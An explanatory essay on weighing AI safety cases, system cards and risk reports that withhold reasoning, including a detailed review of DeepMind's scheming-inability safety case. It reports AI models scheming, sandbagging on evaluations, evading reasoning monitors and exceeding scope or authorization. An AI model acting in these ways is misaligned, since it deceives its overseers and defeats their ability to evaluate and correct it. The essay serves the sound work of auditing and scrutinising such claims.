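# How to Weigh AI Safety Cases and Capability Reports Whose Reasoning Is Not Published

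## What AI developers publish about safety, and what they withhold

The companies that build the most capable AI models, of which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known, publish documents about the safety of those models, usually on or near the day of release. These documents contain test results, descriptions of safeguards and a conclusion, most often that the model is safe enough to release. They rarely contain all of the analysis behind the conclusion, so readers usually have to judge it without seeing the rest. Capability reports raise the same difficulty, because a claim that a model is safe often rests on a claim that it cannot do something dangerous.

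### The documents

Most of the evidence comes from capability evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do. The most important for safety test for dangerous abilities, such as finding unknown flaws in software or helping someone make a pathogen. Developers compare the results with capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which they have said they will need stronger safeguards. They set these thresholds in safety frameworks, their company policies on severe risk. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, surveyed twelve such policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found capability thresholds in nine. OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, has two levels. A model reaches High if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm by an existing route, and Critical if it opens a new kind of route with no ready precedent.

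A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model, describing its tests, results and safeguards. Google calls these reports "model cards". Google DeepMind summarises its evaluation results in the cards and publishes the full results in separate safety reports.

In a risk report, a developer gathers the evidence for and against serious risk from its models and gives an overall assessment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) opens by listing three differences from the company's system cards: it covers safeguards and security as well as the models' abilities; it includes every model the company runs, even those used only internally; and it gives an overall rating for each risk. Anthropic rates sabotage by a model working inside an organisation as "Very low but not negligible", and help with novel chemical or biological weapons as "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty".

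In a safety case, a developer argues step by step that its system is safe enough for a particular use, and backs the argument with evidence. Nuclear power and aviation had safety cases long before AI. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts: the objectives the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which they hold. The developer bears the burden of proof, so the reviewer assumes the system is unsafe until a convincing argument shows otherwise. Test results and lists of good practices are not safety cases on their own, because the developer still has to explain why they are enough. A system card often contains the material for a safety case but not the argument connecting it. Risk reports come closer to a safety case, though specialists dispute which of the two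 is more useful for making decisions.

### From a test score to a release

OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* on 3 September 2026 with GPT-6 Astra, then its most capable model. The card gives a short example of how the company decided whether Astra had reached the Critical level in biology, which would include the ability to help an expert develop a highly dangerous new biological threat.

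OpenAI tested this indirectly, using stand-in tasks. In one, Astra received data on 5,000 variants of the outer shell of AAV, a virus that researchers use to carry genes into cells. Each variant was labeled with a score for how well the virus packages itself with that shell. Astra then had to predict the scores of 1,100 other variants. OpenAI measured how closely Astra's ranking matched the laboratory's, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Astra scored 0.528, below OpenAI's threshold of 0.600.

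The steps from there to a release are these. Astra fell short on the AAV test and on three others, so OpenAI concluded that it was not Critical in biology. It therefore needed the biological safeguards for the High level and no more. OpenAI's leadership judged the safeguards sufficient, and the company released the model. (In cybersecurity OpenAI reached the opposite finding, that Astra was Critical, and needed stronger safeguards there.)

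The argument depends on three assumptions besides the score. The first is that skill at predicting how a viral shell packages is a fair proxy for skill at designing a weapon. The second is that OpenAI's elicitation was good enough, meaning the prompting, tools, attempts and training it used to bring out the model's best performance. OpenAI itself describes its evaluations as a lower bound on what the model might do. The third is that 0.600 is the right threshold. OpenAI calls that figure preliminary and attributes it to "internal and external expert guidance", but gives almost no other explanation for it. Astra's score, which OpenAI reports to three decimal places, would have crossed a threshold of 0.500.

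### Four forms of non-disclosure

Developers hold material back in four ways, which differ mainly in how much a reader can tell about the gap.

A redaction is a marked removal of material from a published document. Anthropic's February risk report lists one appendix in its contents only as "[Appendix redacted]". The title is hidden, but readers can see that the appendix comes between one on protection levels and one on the security of model weights, the files that make up a trained model.

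An omission is material left out with no mark that it exists. Good examples are scarce because a successful omission leaves no trace. The cases that come to light tend to be large, such as a whole missing document. Fortune (2025) reported in April that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without any model card, although the company had promised at a summit in Seoul the year before to disclose its models' capabilities, limitations and risk assessments. A spokesperson told Fortune that a report was "forthcoming", and Google DeepMind later published a card. If a company ran a single test, disliked the result and never mentioned it, the omission would be much harder to discover.

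Sometimes a developer publishes a summary instead of data. OpenAI calls the safeguards part of the Astra card "a public summary of our internal Safeguards Report". The internal report, not the summary, informed the decision to launch.

Controlled access means showing withheld material to chosen reviewers who must keep it confidential. To test its biological safeguards, OpenAI wrote three attack scenarios, each with a different pathogen and attacker, and showed them only to "select trusted third parties".

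Outsiders can deal with redactions more easily than with summaries or controlled access, because a redaction at least shows them what to ask for. Readers can mistake a summary for a complete account. Controlled access helps the public only to the extent that the chosen reviewers report back.

### Why developers withhold

OpenAI's reasons for withholding material in the Astra card mostly concern attackers. It withholds parts of the Safeguards Report because they contain details "potentially useful to attackers", and the biological scenarios because they are possible information hazards (true information whose spread could cause harm). During testing, Astra also found unknown flaws in a browser and an operating-system kernel and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI reasonably withheld the product names and the mechanics of these attacks because some of the affected systems might still be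 unpatched.

Protecting trade secrets is another common reason for withholding details. Google describes the protections on Gemini 4 Argon, its new frontier model of autumn 2026, only in outline. The blogger thezvi complained in *Gemini 4 Argon* that "for trade secret reasons this is all kept vague". This is his interpretation of Google's motive, but it is plausible because rivals would learn from a full description.

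Developers also withhold test questions because later models may train on the answers once the questions are public, and the test then no longer measures the models' ability. One of OpenAI's biology tests, a set of 60 questions on hands-on laboratory knowledge, has never been published, and OpenAI considers it uncontaminated partly for that reason.

Legal duties can also require developers to withhold information. Three of the tests for the Critical level in biology use unpublished data from outside scientists and companies, who may well insist on confidentiality. Some test transcripts should also stay unpublished to protect privacy. OpenAI draws some of its hardest test conversations from what real users typed, and its tests for users under 18 include examples about self-harm and eating disorders.

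Less creditable causes can produce the same gaps. A company in a hurry may not have finished the analysis, the evidence may be weak in ways that a summary hides better than a table, or the result may be embarrassing. These causes are hard to document because no company gives them as its reason. The late Gemini 2.5 model card is consistent with haste, but nothing in Google's statement establishes it. *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn...* (IBTimes UK, November 2026) relays an Axios report in which unnamed employees feared that their leaders would put profit before safety. This second-hand account suggests that people inside the companies feel commercial pressure, but it is far from evidence that anyone buried a result.

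Developers sometimes publish unfavorable findings too. In the Astra card, OpenAI reported that if the model tried to underperform on tests covertly, the company "would likely be unable to catch it reliably". A developer that wanted to publish only good news would have left that out, especially since it weakens the card's own test results. Developers probably have mixed motives for most omissions, and a reader cannot tell from an omission alone which motive led to it.

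### Three kinds of reader

How much the gaps matter depends on who is reading.

Members of the public have only the published text, so they can check whether the numbers support the conclusion and notice when the text changes. For example, according to the change log for the Astra card, OpenAI removed a comparison plot on 9 September "to reduce confusion" and corrected its scores on a health benchmark on 22 September after finding a misconfigured test. But the public cannot repeat the most important tests. OpenAI tested for some of the dangerous biological abilities using a "helpful-only" version of Astra, which does not refuse requests the way the public version does and is not available to ordinary users.

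Auditors see far more than the public does, but only what the developer agrees to show them, in the time the developer allows. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risk, tested helpful-only versions of Astra before release, with OpenAI's protective filters switched off. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models by agreement with their developers, examined whether Astra could evade the systems that monitor its reasoning. It could not complete the part of the work in which Astra would have carried out tasks as an agent, and it warned that limited testing time had reduced the depth of its analysis. For long simulated cyberattacks, the material AISI received lacked up to 80% of the summaries of the model's reasoning.

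Where the law allows, a regulator can demand a document that an auditor could only request, and can act on what it finds. Some laws also require developers to publish information, such as California's Senate Bill 53, which obliges large developers to publish a framework that covers how they set and assess thresholds. Buhl and colleagues point out that in some industries the same body reviews the safety case and makes the decision. An auditor usually only reviews the case, and the public has neither role.

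### Release decisions in 2026

The simplest argument for releasing a model is inability, meaning that test scores show the model cannot do the dangerous thing. Buhl and colleagues expected in 2024 that this argument would work for the models of the day, but that developers of much more dangerous models would have to argue from their safeguards instead. By 2026 the leading developers were doing so. Developers can publish scores fairly easily, but a full account of their safeguards would also show people how to get around them, which gives developers their best excuse for secrecy.

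The release of GPT-6 Astra shows the change. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the system card, announced that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity and that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". It reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, where an attacker words a request to get past the model's refusals, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Whether 91.5% is enough depends on what an attacker could do with the remaining 8.5%, and on how much of it the other layers of protection would catch. OpenAI relied on its internal Safeguards Report for the fullest version of that analysis.

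Google was in a similar position with Gemini 4 Argon. It could not rule out that, without protections, the model was approaching thresholds for help with cyberattacks and with biological weapons. The case for release therefore relied on the protections, and thezvi found that part of the case vague. Google published a 14-page model card and a 217-page safety report. He welcomed the extra material but often could not tell what the scores meant. In the model card, the only result given for red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack the model, was that it "satisfied required launch thresholds".

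Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September because it was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization", and released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months later. To judge how far the new model fixes this problem, a reader would need test results for the unreleased one. In passages of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI rates the new model Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology, and, for the first time for a model it has released to the public, High in AI self-improvement.

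In an older industry with a settled method, a bare conclusion can be informative. If everyone tests a part the same way, readers know what "it passed" means. AI has no such method yet. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, find a notable lack of stable scientific consensus in the field, and that emerging safety practices often fit badly with established risk management. "We assessed the risk and found it low" might therefore describe very different amounts of work at two companies.

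An assessor starts by writing out the argument, from the conclusion down to the evidence, and marking any claim that would undermine the conclusion if it were false. Where the developer gives no reasons for a claim, the assessor estimates how far the developer's word alone should shift their opinion. They check whether the developer has described its tests well enough for anyone to judge them, and whether its comparisons with other models are fair. They then consider what is missing and whether it could change the conclusion. If outside reviewers have seen the missing material, the assessor looks at what those reviewers found, what access they had and how free they were to publish. A regulator can then demand what is still missing. Finally, the assessor accepts the conclusion, accepts it with conditions or rejects it, often without having seen all the reasoning.

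## Setting out the argument and finding the missing parts

An assessor has to write out an argument before they can see what is missing from it, and developers rarely do this for them. Even a long safety report can leave out the reasoning that connects its test results to its conclusion. Engineers in older industries have a notation that makes such gaps visible, and an outsider can use it with only the public text.

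### Claims, arguments and evidence

The safety firm Adelard developed the notation engineers call CAE and defines its elements in *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)*. A claim is a statement that a reader can judge true or false, such as "Unit testing is complete". Evidence is something a reader can look up, such as a report on the reliability of the hardware. An argument is the reason the evidence, or a group of smaller claims, supports the claim above it. A finished case looks like a tree, with the conclusion at the top and the evidence at the bottom.

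Adelard lets authors skip the argument when the step is obvious. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, are stricter. They want each step to be deductive, meaning that if the smaller claims are true, the claim above them must be true too. Few steps are deductive without an added claim. Suppose a developer tests four ways a model could cause harm and finds that it fails at all of them. The model is safe only if there is no fifth way. Bloomfield and Rushby call this kind of added claim a side claim, and it needs evidence like any other. Authors who don't have that evidence yet can insert a placeholder that reads "something missing here".

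An outside assessor can use the placeholder too. Where the published claims could all be true and the conclusion still false, the assessor adds the claim needed for the conclusion to follow and notes that the developer has not made it.

*Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) also separates what a piece of evidence is from what it means. Astra's score on the viral-shell test is evidence, and OpenAI's view that the model was not Critical in biology is part of how the company interpreted it. A reader can accept the score and still doubt that interpretation.

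### Rebuilding a case from its public text

The reviewer first writes down the top claim in the developer's own words, including its qualifiers, since "almost certainly cannot" and "cannot" are different claims. The reviewer then records which version of the model the claim covers, with what tools, memory and safeguards, and who will use the model, for what, and under whose supervision.

The assessor also needs to know how long the claim holds. This is harder to judge for AI than for most machines. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers discover a model's abilities after training instead of designing them in. A supplier may also change a model without notifying the companies that build on it.

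The assessor writes the sub-claims under the top claim, with the reasoning that joins them and the evidence for each, and then gives every part one of four marks. A part is *shown* if the text contains enough for a reader to check it, *summarised* if the developer reports a result or an analysis without the material behind it, *asserted* if the developer states it with little or no support, and *absent* if the argument needs it but the text omits it. In the Astra example, OpenAI summarised the test result and did little more than assert the threshold. The marks record only how much the developer disclosed, so a part marked *shown* can still be weak.

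Some gaps in an argument don't affect its conclusion. The simplest way to find out whether the conclusion depends on a claim is to cross the claim out and reread the argument. Claims that the conclusion depends on, but that the developer has only asserted, deserve most of the assessor's time.

### Searching for defeaters

A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim or a step in the argument. Bloomfield and Rushby describe two kinds. An undercutting defeater breaks the link between the evidence and the claim, so the claim is unsupported but may still be true. In their example, engineers have a method for judging whether a system has passed its tests. They validated the method thoroughly against the previous version of the system, but the requirements have since changed, so the validation is not evidence that the method works for the new requirements. A rebutting defeater is evidence that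 the claim is false.

A determined critic can always think of another doubt, so the method needs a stopping rule. Bloomfield and Rushby say the search can stop when no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion. Smaller doubts can stay if the safety case's authors have examined them and decided to accept them. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) explains that if a defeater is left unresolved, the claim it affects counts as unsupported, and so does every claim above it, including the top-level claim.

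This gives authors a reason to dismiss defeaters. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes that authors record the rationale for each defeater, the assumptions behind it and the damage it could do to the argument, so that a reviewer can check why they dismissed it. Counting resolved defeaters is a poor substitute. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes one such measure, under which a case with seven of its ten known defeaters resolved scores 7|10. The measure does not define how much confidence each resolution adds, and the three unresolved defeaters may be the most important.

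### DeepMind's argument about scheming

In May 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, a paper by Mary Phuong and colleagues. The safety case concerns scheming, in which an AI covertly pursues goals that its developer did not intend. DeepMind argued that the model could not do severe harm even if it had bad goals, and did not try to prove that its goals were good.

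*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, April 2026) examined the case using Assurance 2.0. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months, or about four person-months in total. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified the top claim before they began and could comment on a draft near the end. Bloomfield co-invented Assurance 2.0, so it is unsurprising that the review found many departures from the method's rules. Those departures matter less than gaps that would worry an assessor using any method.

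According to the reviewers, DeepMind's argument has two branches. One is that to cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans and have basic situational awareness, which means knowing facts about itself and its surroundings and being able to use them. DeepMind based the stealth requirement on an analogy with employees. Ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging the company, so an AI under comparable oversight would have to be as good at hiding as they are. DeepMind cited expert consensus for the situational awareness requirement.

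In the other branch, DeepMind claimed that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked top human-level stealth, sufficient situational awareness, or both. It supported this claim with five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness.

The logic is valid. If harm requires both abilities, a model that lacks either one cannot cause it. Even if the analogy with employees fails and a model could do severe harm with very little stealth, the conclusion still follows, provided that harm requires situational awareness and the model lacks it. Barrett and colleagues call the assumption about oversight load-bearing, but logically only the stealth half of the argument depends on it.

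The backup is weaker than it looks, because one fault could undermine both halves. For example, a model could deliberately do badly on both sets of tests, which researchers call sandbagging. The reviewers also doubt that harm requires both abilities. If either might be enough, DeepMind has to show that the model lacks both, and the reviewers recommend rewriting the argument that way.

The table below applies the four marks to the case as Barrett and colleagues describe it.

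| Part of the case | What DeepMind published | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of "severe harm" | Examples, but no threshold | Absent |
| System covered | The models tested, but not the tools, memory or permissions of the deployed system | Absent |
| Use covered | "Internal deployment", without the teams, tasks or supervision | Asserted |
| Period covered | Immediate successors within four months | Asserted |
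| Severe harm requires situational awareness | Two cited works | Shown |
| Ordinary oversight stops human employees from causing severe harm | A short paragraph of analogy | Asserted |
| AI will be under oversight at least as strong | The claim, and DeepMind's own doubts about it | Asserted |
| The model does poorly on the tests | Open-source tests and their results | Shown |
| Doing poorly on the tests means lacking the ability in deployment | Little argument for the step | Asserted |
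| Hazards | Three kinds of sabotage, described in prose | Summarised |
| Confidence in the top claim | "Almost certainly" in the abstract, with no analysis | Absent |

### What the reviewers could not find

In a separate paper, DeepMind had written that society, not the company, should decide which harms count as severe. That may be politically sensible, but nobody can review a claim whose central term is undefined. Barrett and colleagues had to define severe harm themselves, as a single incident causing more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties.

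They could not find a model of the system either, so they built one with eleven components, including the memory, the tools, the access controls, the monitors and the people who approve the AI's work. By their account, DeepMind's tests covered only one component, the language model. This matters because the other components can supply what the language model lacks. For example, the language model does not have to work out how to get into a restricted system if somebody has left the credentials in its instructions.

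The description of the deployment was just as vague. "Internal deployment" could mean Google DeepMind or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Android and Google Cloud. The same mistake could do far more damage in one of those products than in a research team.

DeepMind discussed sabotage of code, research and decisions, but it published no log of hazards with their causes and severity, and no argument that its list was complete. The reviewers drew up their own scenarios in which harm could occur. In one, a coding assistant changes some settings on a system close to live service, a colleague approves the change, and Google Cloud fails for airlines and hospitals. The assistant could cause this without stealth, situational awareness or scheming. DeepMind could answer by limiting its top claim to harm from scheming, since the current wording is broader.

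The abstract of DeepMind's paper describes the models as "almost certainly incapable" of such harm, but the diagram of the argument describes them as simply unable to cause it. DeepMind did not analyse how confident it was in the top claim or how confident it needed to be. The reviewers did not estimate this either, because they saw little point in measuring confidence in an argument with unresolved defeaters.

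### The counter-examples

The claim that ordinary oversight stops humans from causing severe harm can be tested directly by looking for humans who have caused it. The reviewers' best example is a faulty update that the security company CrowdStrike sent out in July 2024, which crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. They also cite Knight Capital, a trading firm that deployed erroneous code in August 2012, sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. Access to a privileged system and a failure of the ordinary checks were enough to cause both disasters, without anyone needing to hide anything.

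CrowdStrike is a much better example than Knight Capital, whose losses were less than half of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold. The CrowdStrike update was a mistake, so it does not show that sabotage is easy. But if a mistake can pass the ordinary checks, so can a deliberate change that looks like a mistake, and making one would hardly take world-class stealth.

DeepMind could still reply that a computer outage is not severe harm. A separate DeepMind paper describes severe harms as incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity", and people can reasonably disagree about whether the CrowdStrike outage qualifies. If the safety case defined severe harm, readers could settle whether the counter-example works.

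The reviewers also read the two works that DeepMind cited for the expert consensus on situational awareness. Both support the idea that deliberate scheming takes some situational awareness, but neither establishes how much, and one also discusses ways an AI could go wrong without any. DeepMind disclosed this evidence in full, but it does not support the claim it was cited for.

### Weighing the tests

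For the test results, the reviewers tried confirmation theory, a branch of philosophy concerned with how strongly evidence supports a claim. The idea is to compare how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false. Bloomfield and Rushby describe several ways to measure this, including one by Kemeny and Oppenheim:

(P(E | C) − P(E | not C)) / (P(E | C) + P(E | not C))

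Here P(E | C) is the probability of seeing the evidence E if the claim C is true. The result is positive when the evidence supports the claim, negative when it counts against the claim, and close to zero when the evidence is about equally likely whether or not the claim is true.

Barrett and colleagues used grades such as "moderate" and "weak" instead of probabilities, because probabilities would have been highly subjective, the tests overlapped, and the main disputes were about what the tests measured. The two reviewers who did this work found that it forced them to look at the evidence from different angles, but its outputs were "not directly useful". They recommend it to reviewers with time to spare.

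They found moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro does not reliably show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacks the stealth that would matter in a real deployment. The grades for situational awareness followed the same pattern.

The formula helps explain the difference. A model with no stealth would do badly on the tests, so P(E | C) is high for both claims. But for the claim about deployment, P(E | not C) is also fairly high, because a model that could be stealthy in practice might still do badly on the tests. It might plan poorly, be sandbagging, or need the memory and tools of a real deployment to do well. A poor score is therefore only weak evidence for the claim about deployment.

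The tests were also less varied than their number suggests. The reviewers gave much weight to only two of the five stealth tests, because those two measured concealment fairly directly. The other three depended heavily on abilities such as planning or persuasion. Of the eleven tests of situational awareness, nine depended on the same kind of realisation, so the reviewers counted about three distinct tests. Most took place in a single session, whereas a deployed model with a memory could learn about its surroundings over many sessions.

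One of the reviewers' objections sets too high a standard. They note that safety engineers typically want the probability of a catastrophic failure to be around one in a billion, and that testing a system from the outside cannot establish a figure that low. They are right, but no developer could meet that standard for a current model by testing alone, so we cannot use it to tell a good AI safety case from a poor one. The reviewers accept that the shortcomings they found reflect the state of the field and are not peculiar to DeepMind.

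### What the case was for

DeepMind made most of this criticism possible by publishing its argument and tests. The reviewers praise it for releasing the tests and for being unusually explicit about the case's structure, dependence on tests and weak points. They list 20 defeaters and credit 10 of them to DeepMind, which had already noted, for example, that an AI can act faster than the people watching it and that DeepMind's own human baselines were few and noisy. But DeepMind did not explain why the remaining risk was acceptable. A company that published only its conclusion would have given reviewers far less to criticise, but that would not be a reason to trust it more.

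It is also unclear whether DeepMind relied on the case to release anything. The model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro cites it, which suggests it played some role in the decision, but DeepMind's later safety framework calls its approach to misalignment exploratory. Barrett and colleagues could not tell whether the case was a research exercise or support for a release, and they applied the standard for a release decision. The gaps are serious if the case supported a release, but if it was a research exercise, the lack of a hazard log is hardly a fault, since few research papers have one. An assessor should therefore look for a statement of purpose before judging anything else.

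Google DeepMind appears not to have replied to the review in public. Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) reports the nearest thing to a reply, a general defence from eight months earlier in which a spokesperson said the company stood by its testing and reporting. That defence answered a different complaint, from a group of lawmakers, about the late and "minimal" model card. The lack of a public reply to the review is weak evidence of anything, since companies ignore both good and bad criticism.

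### Absent evidence and bad evidence

When evidence is missing, the assessor should ask for it. Google presumably has some arrangements for overseeing its internal AI systems, and it may have a hazard log. Until DeepMind provides this evidence, the assessor should treat the claims that depend on it as unresolved. The top claim lacks support in the meantime, so a regulator could reasonably refuse to rely on it.

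Asking for more documents does not help when the evidence is bad. DeepMind has already published its tests of situational awareness, and disclosing more will not make them broader. DeepMind would have to run better tests or make a smaller claim. If a counter-example contradicts a claim outright, as CrowdStrike's may, the developer has to rewrite the claim or strengthen the safeguards until the claim is true.

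An assessor who treats a gap as a failure may reject a sound case from a developer that had good reason to withhold something. Treating bad evidence as a gap means the assessor will wait for a document that cannot help. Developers can make the first mistake less likely by following Barrett and colleagues' recommendation to at least disclose that the withheld evidence exists and explain what part it plays in the argument.

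It makes sense to ask for missing material before weighing the rest. The reviewers write that with closer contact they could have rejected the case early and requested the missing system model and risk analysis before spending more time on it. They had seen many of the problems on a first reading, at least once they pooled their notes. This is encouraging for reviewers who have less than four person-months, though those with more experience of AI and safety work noticed more.

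A later paper by some of the same people, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, August 2026), treats DeepMind's case in much this way. In its example, a fictional robotics company must decide whether to let an AI coding agent write code for robots that work alongside people. The paper starts from DeepMind's case as a ready-made component, withdraws the assumption about oversight that the company would have inherited from it, and then develops the company's own argument about how it will oversee the code.

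## How far an unexplained conclusion should move a reader

An assessor who asks for missing evidence may never receive it. The developer's conclusion is still some evidence, because a developer that found its model dangerous might have said so. Its weight depends mainly on whether the developer would have published the same conclusion if it were false.

### The likelihood ratio

Statisticians measure this with the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the report if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false:

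P(report | claim true) / P(report | claim false)

Kemeny and Oppenheim's formula compares the same two probabilities, but the ratio is easier to use. By Bayes' theorem, a reader multiplies their prior odds on the claim by the ratio to get the odds they should give it now. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) calls such evidence neutral.

Here is an invented example. A reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model is over a capability threshold, so the odds are 4 to 1 that it is below. The developer announces that the model is below the threshold and explains nothing. When a model really is below, this developer says so 95% of the time. (The other 5% of the time, the test overstates what the model can do.)

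Suppose the developer used a good test, which would wrongly reassure it about only 10% of the models that are over the threshold. The ratio is 95/10, or 9.5. The odds rise from 4 to 1 to 38 to 1, and the chance that the model is over the threshold falls from 20% to about 2.6%. If the test was poor and would wrongly reassure the developer in 60% of such cases, the ratio is only about 1.6, and the chance falls to about 13.6%.

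The developer's announcement is the same in both cases, so a reader who sees only that cannot tell which test was used. If the reader considers the two tests equally likely, the probability of a false reassurance is 35%, and the chance that the model is over the threshold falls to about 8.4%, more than three times the figure for the good test. Leaving the test undescribed therefore makes a developer with a good test much less credible and one with a poor test somewhat more credible.

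The 95% has little effect on the result. Lowering it to 80% would raise the figure for the good test only from 2.6% to 3.0%. An assessor should focus on the other probability, that the developer would publish this reassurance about a model that was over the threshold. That probability is higher if elicitation was weak, the model sandbagged, the test measured the wrong skill, or the developer chose the threshold after seeing the score.

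### What silence shows

Sometimes a developer withholds even its conclusion. It might redact a result, or publish nothing about a test that its competitors report. In 1981 Milgrom and another economist, Sanford Grossman, argued that readers should treat this kind of omission as bad news, and under some conditions as the worst possible news.

Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, explains the argument with students' grades. Suppose grades range evenly from 2.0 to 4.0, and only students with at least 3.8 reveal theirs. The silent students then have an average of 2.9, so anyone above 2.9 looks worse by staying silent than by revealing their grade. Once those students reveal theirs, the silent average drops to 2.45, and everyone above 2.45 has a reason to do the same. Economists call this process unravelling, and it continues until only the students at the very bottom have nothing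 to gain by revealing their grades.

Milgrom applies the idea to a salesman and a buyer, and suggests that it also fits a regulated firm and its regulator. The salesman can withhold facts but not misstate them. If communication costs nothing and the buyer can detect any withholding, the buyer does best to assume that anything withheld is very unfavourable, which Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism". The salesman's best response is to disclose everything.

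AI developers do not disclose everything, so at least one of these conditions must fail. The detection condition often fails, because readers cannot be sceptical about a test they have never heard of.

Disclosure can also be costly. Jovanovic in 1982 and Verrecchia in 1983 showed that a cost stops the unravelling partway. In Smith's version of their models, a firm discloses its quality only if that is above a cut-off T, where c is the cost of disclosing:

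T − c = the average quality of firms below T

Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100. The average below the cut-off is then half the cut-off, which makes the cut-off twice the cost of disclosure. If disclosure costs 10, only firms below 20 stay silent. A firm at exactly 20 does equally well either way, because it can pay 10 for a rating of 20 or say nothing and get the silent firms' average of 10. If disclosure costs 40, every firm below 80 stays silent, and their average is 40, not much below the overall average of 50. Once the cost reaches 50, no firm discloses and readers learn nothing from silence.

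How much readers should infer from missing reasoning depends on how good a reason the developer had to withhold it. OpenAI had an excellent reason not to publish how Astra's software attacks worked, so readers should infer very little from that omission. It is harder to see what OpenAI would lose by explaining its threshold on the viral-shell test, unless the explanation depends on somebody else's confidential data, so readers can reasonably hold that omission against the company a little more.

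The quality of the withheld information matters too. Richardson's *Discretionary Disclosure* (2001) describes a later result of Verrecchia's, in which firms with more precise information disclose more of it because withholding it hurts them more. By the same logic, withholding a result hurts a developer known to have run a large, careful test more than one that ran a rough pilot.

Dye pointed out in 1985 that a silent firm may have nothing to disclose. If readers know this is true of some firms, a firm with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for one of them. In the example with quality from 0 to 100, suppose disclosure is free but one developer in ten never ran the test. The equation that Smith gives for Dye's model implies that developers that did run it stay silent if they score below about 24. If half of them never ran it, the cut-off rises to about 41. It never reaches the average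 of 50, because the silent group always includes some developers with bad news. Inconclusive tests have the same effect. In an example from *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, a seller who knows that a product is poor says nothing, and buyers cannot tell whether the seller is withholding bad news or the test gave no answer.

An assessor can remove much of this cover by asking whether the developer ran the test. Answering yes or no takes almost no effort and helps no attacker, so a refusal to answer comes close to meeting Milgrom's conditions. If the answer is no, the developer is not hiding a bad result, but it has not given any reassurance either, so the reader in the invented example would still be at 20%.

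Real readers are more trusting than they should be under the theory. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports laboratory experiments with a simple game in which a sender held private information and chose whether to disclose it to a receiver. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to act, and their expectations were accurate on average. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not sceptical enough about what senders withheld.

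The public rarely gets this kind of feedback on AI safety reports, because it seldom learns what a developer left out. If the laboratory result holds in practice, ordinary readers probably give developers too much benefit of the doubt, and developers can rely on that. A regulator that regularly obtains withheld material has a better chance of learning.

### Drug trials and the regulator's files

To measure how far selective publication distorts the published record, a researcher must compare it with the complete record. Medicine has a complete record because drug companies must register with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) every trial they intend to use in an application to sell a drug. They must also say in advance how they will analyse the results, and they must hand over the raw data afterwards.

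In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008), Turner, Matthews and colleagues took the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of twelve antidepressants, involving 12,564 patients, and searched medical journals for each trial.

| FDA's judgement | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
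| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |

A doctor who read only the journals would have found that 94% of the published trials were positive, but only 51% of all the trials in the FDA's files were. Eleven of the published reports highlighted a positive result even though the trial had failed to find a statistically significant effect on the outcome it was designed to measure. Nine of those eleven omitted the planned result altogether.

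These counts let us calculate likelihood ratios. A trial that the FDA judged positive had a 97% chance of appearing in a journal as positive, and one that it did not judge positive had a 31% chance. The ratio is about 3, so a published positive result was only modest evidence that the trial had succeeded. Non-publication was much stronger evidence that a trial had been unsuccessful, since 61% of the companies' unsuccessful trials went unpublished, compared with 3% of their successful ones, a ratio of about 23. But only someone with the FDA's list could have known that an unpublished trial existed.

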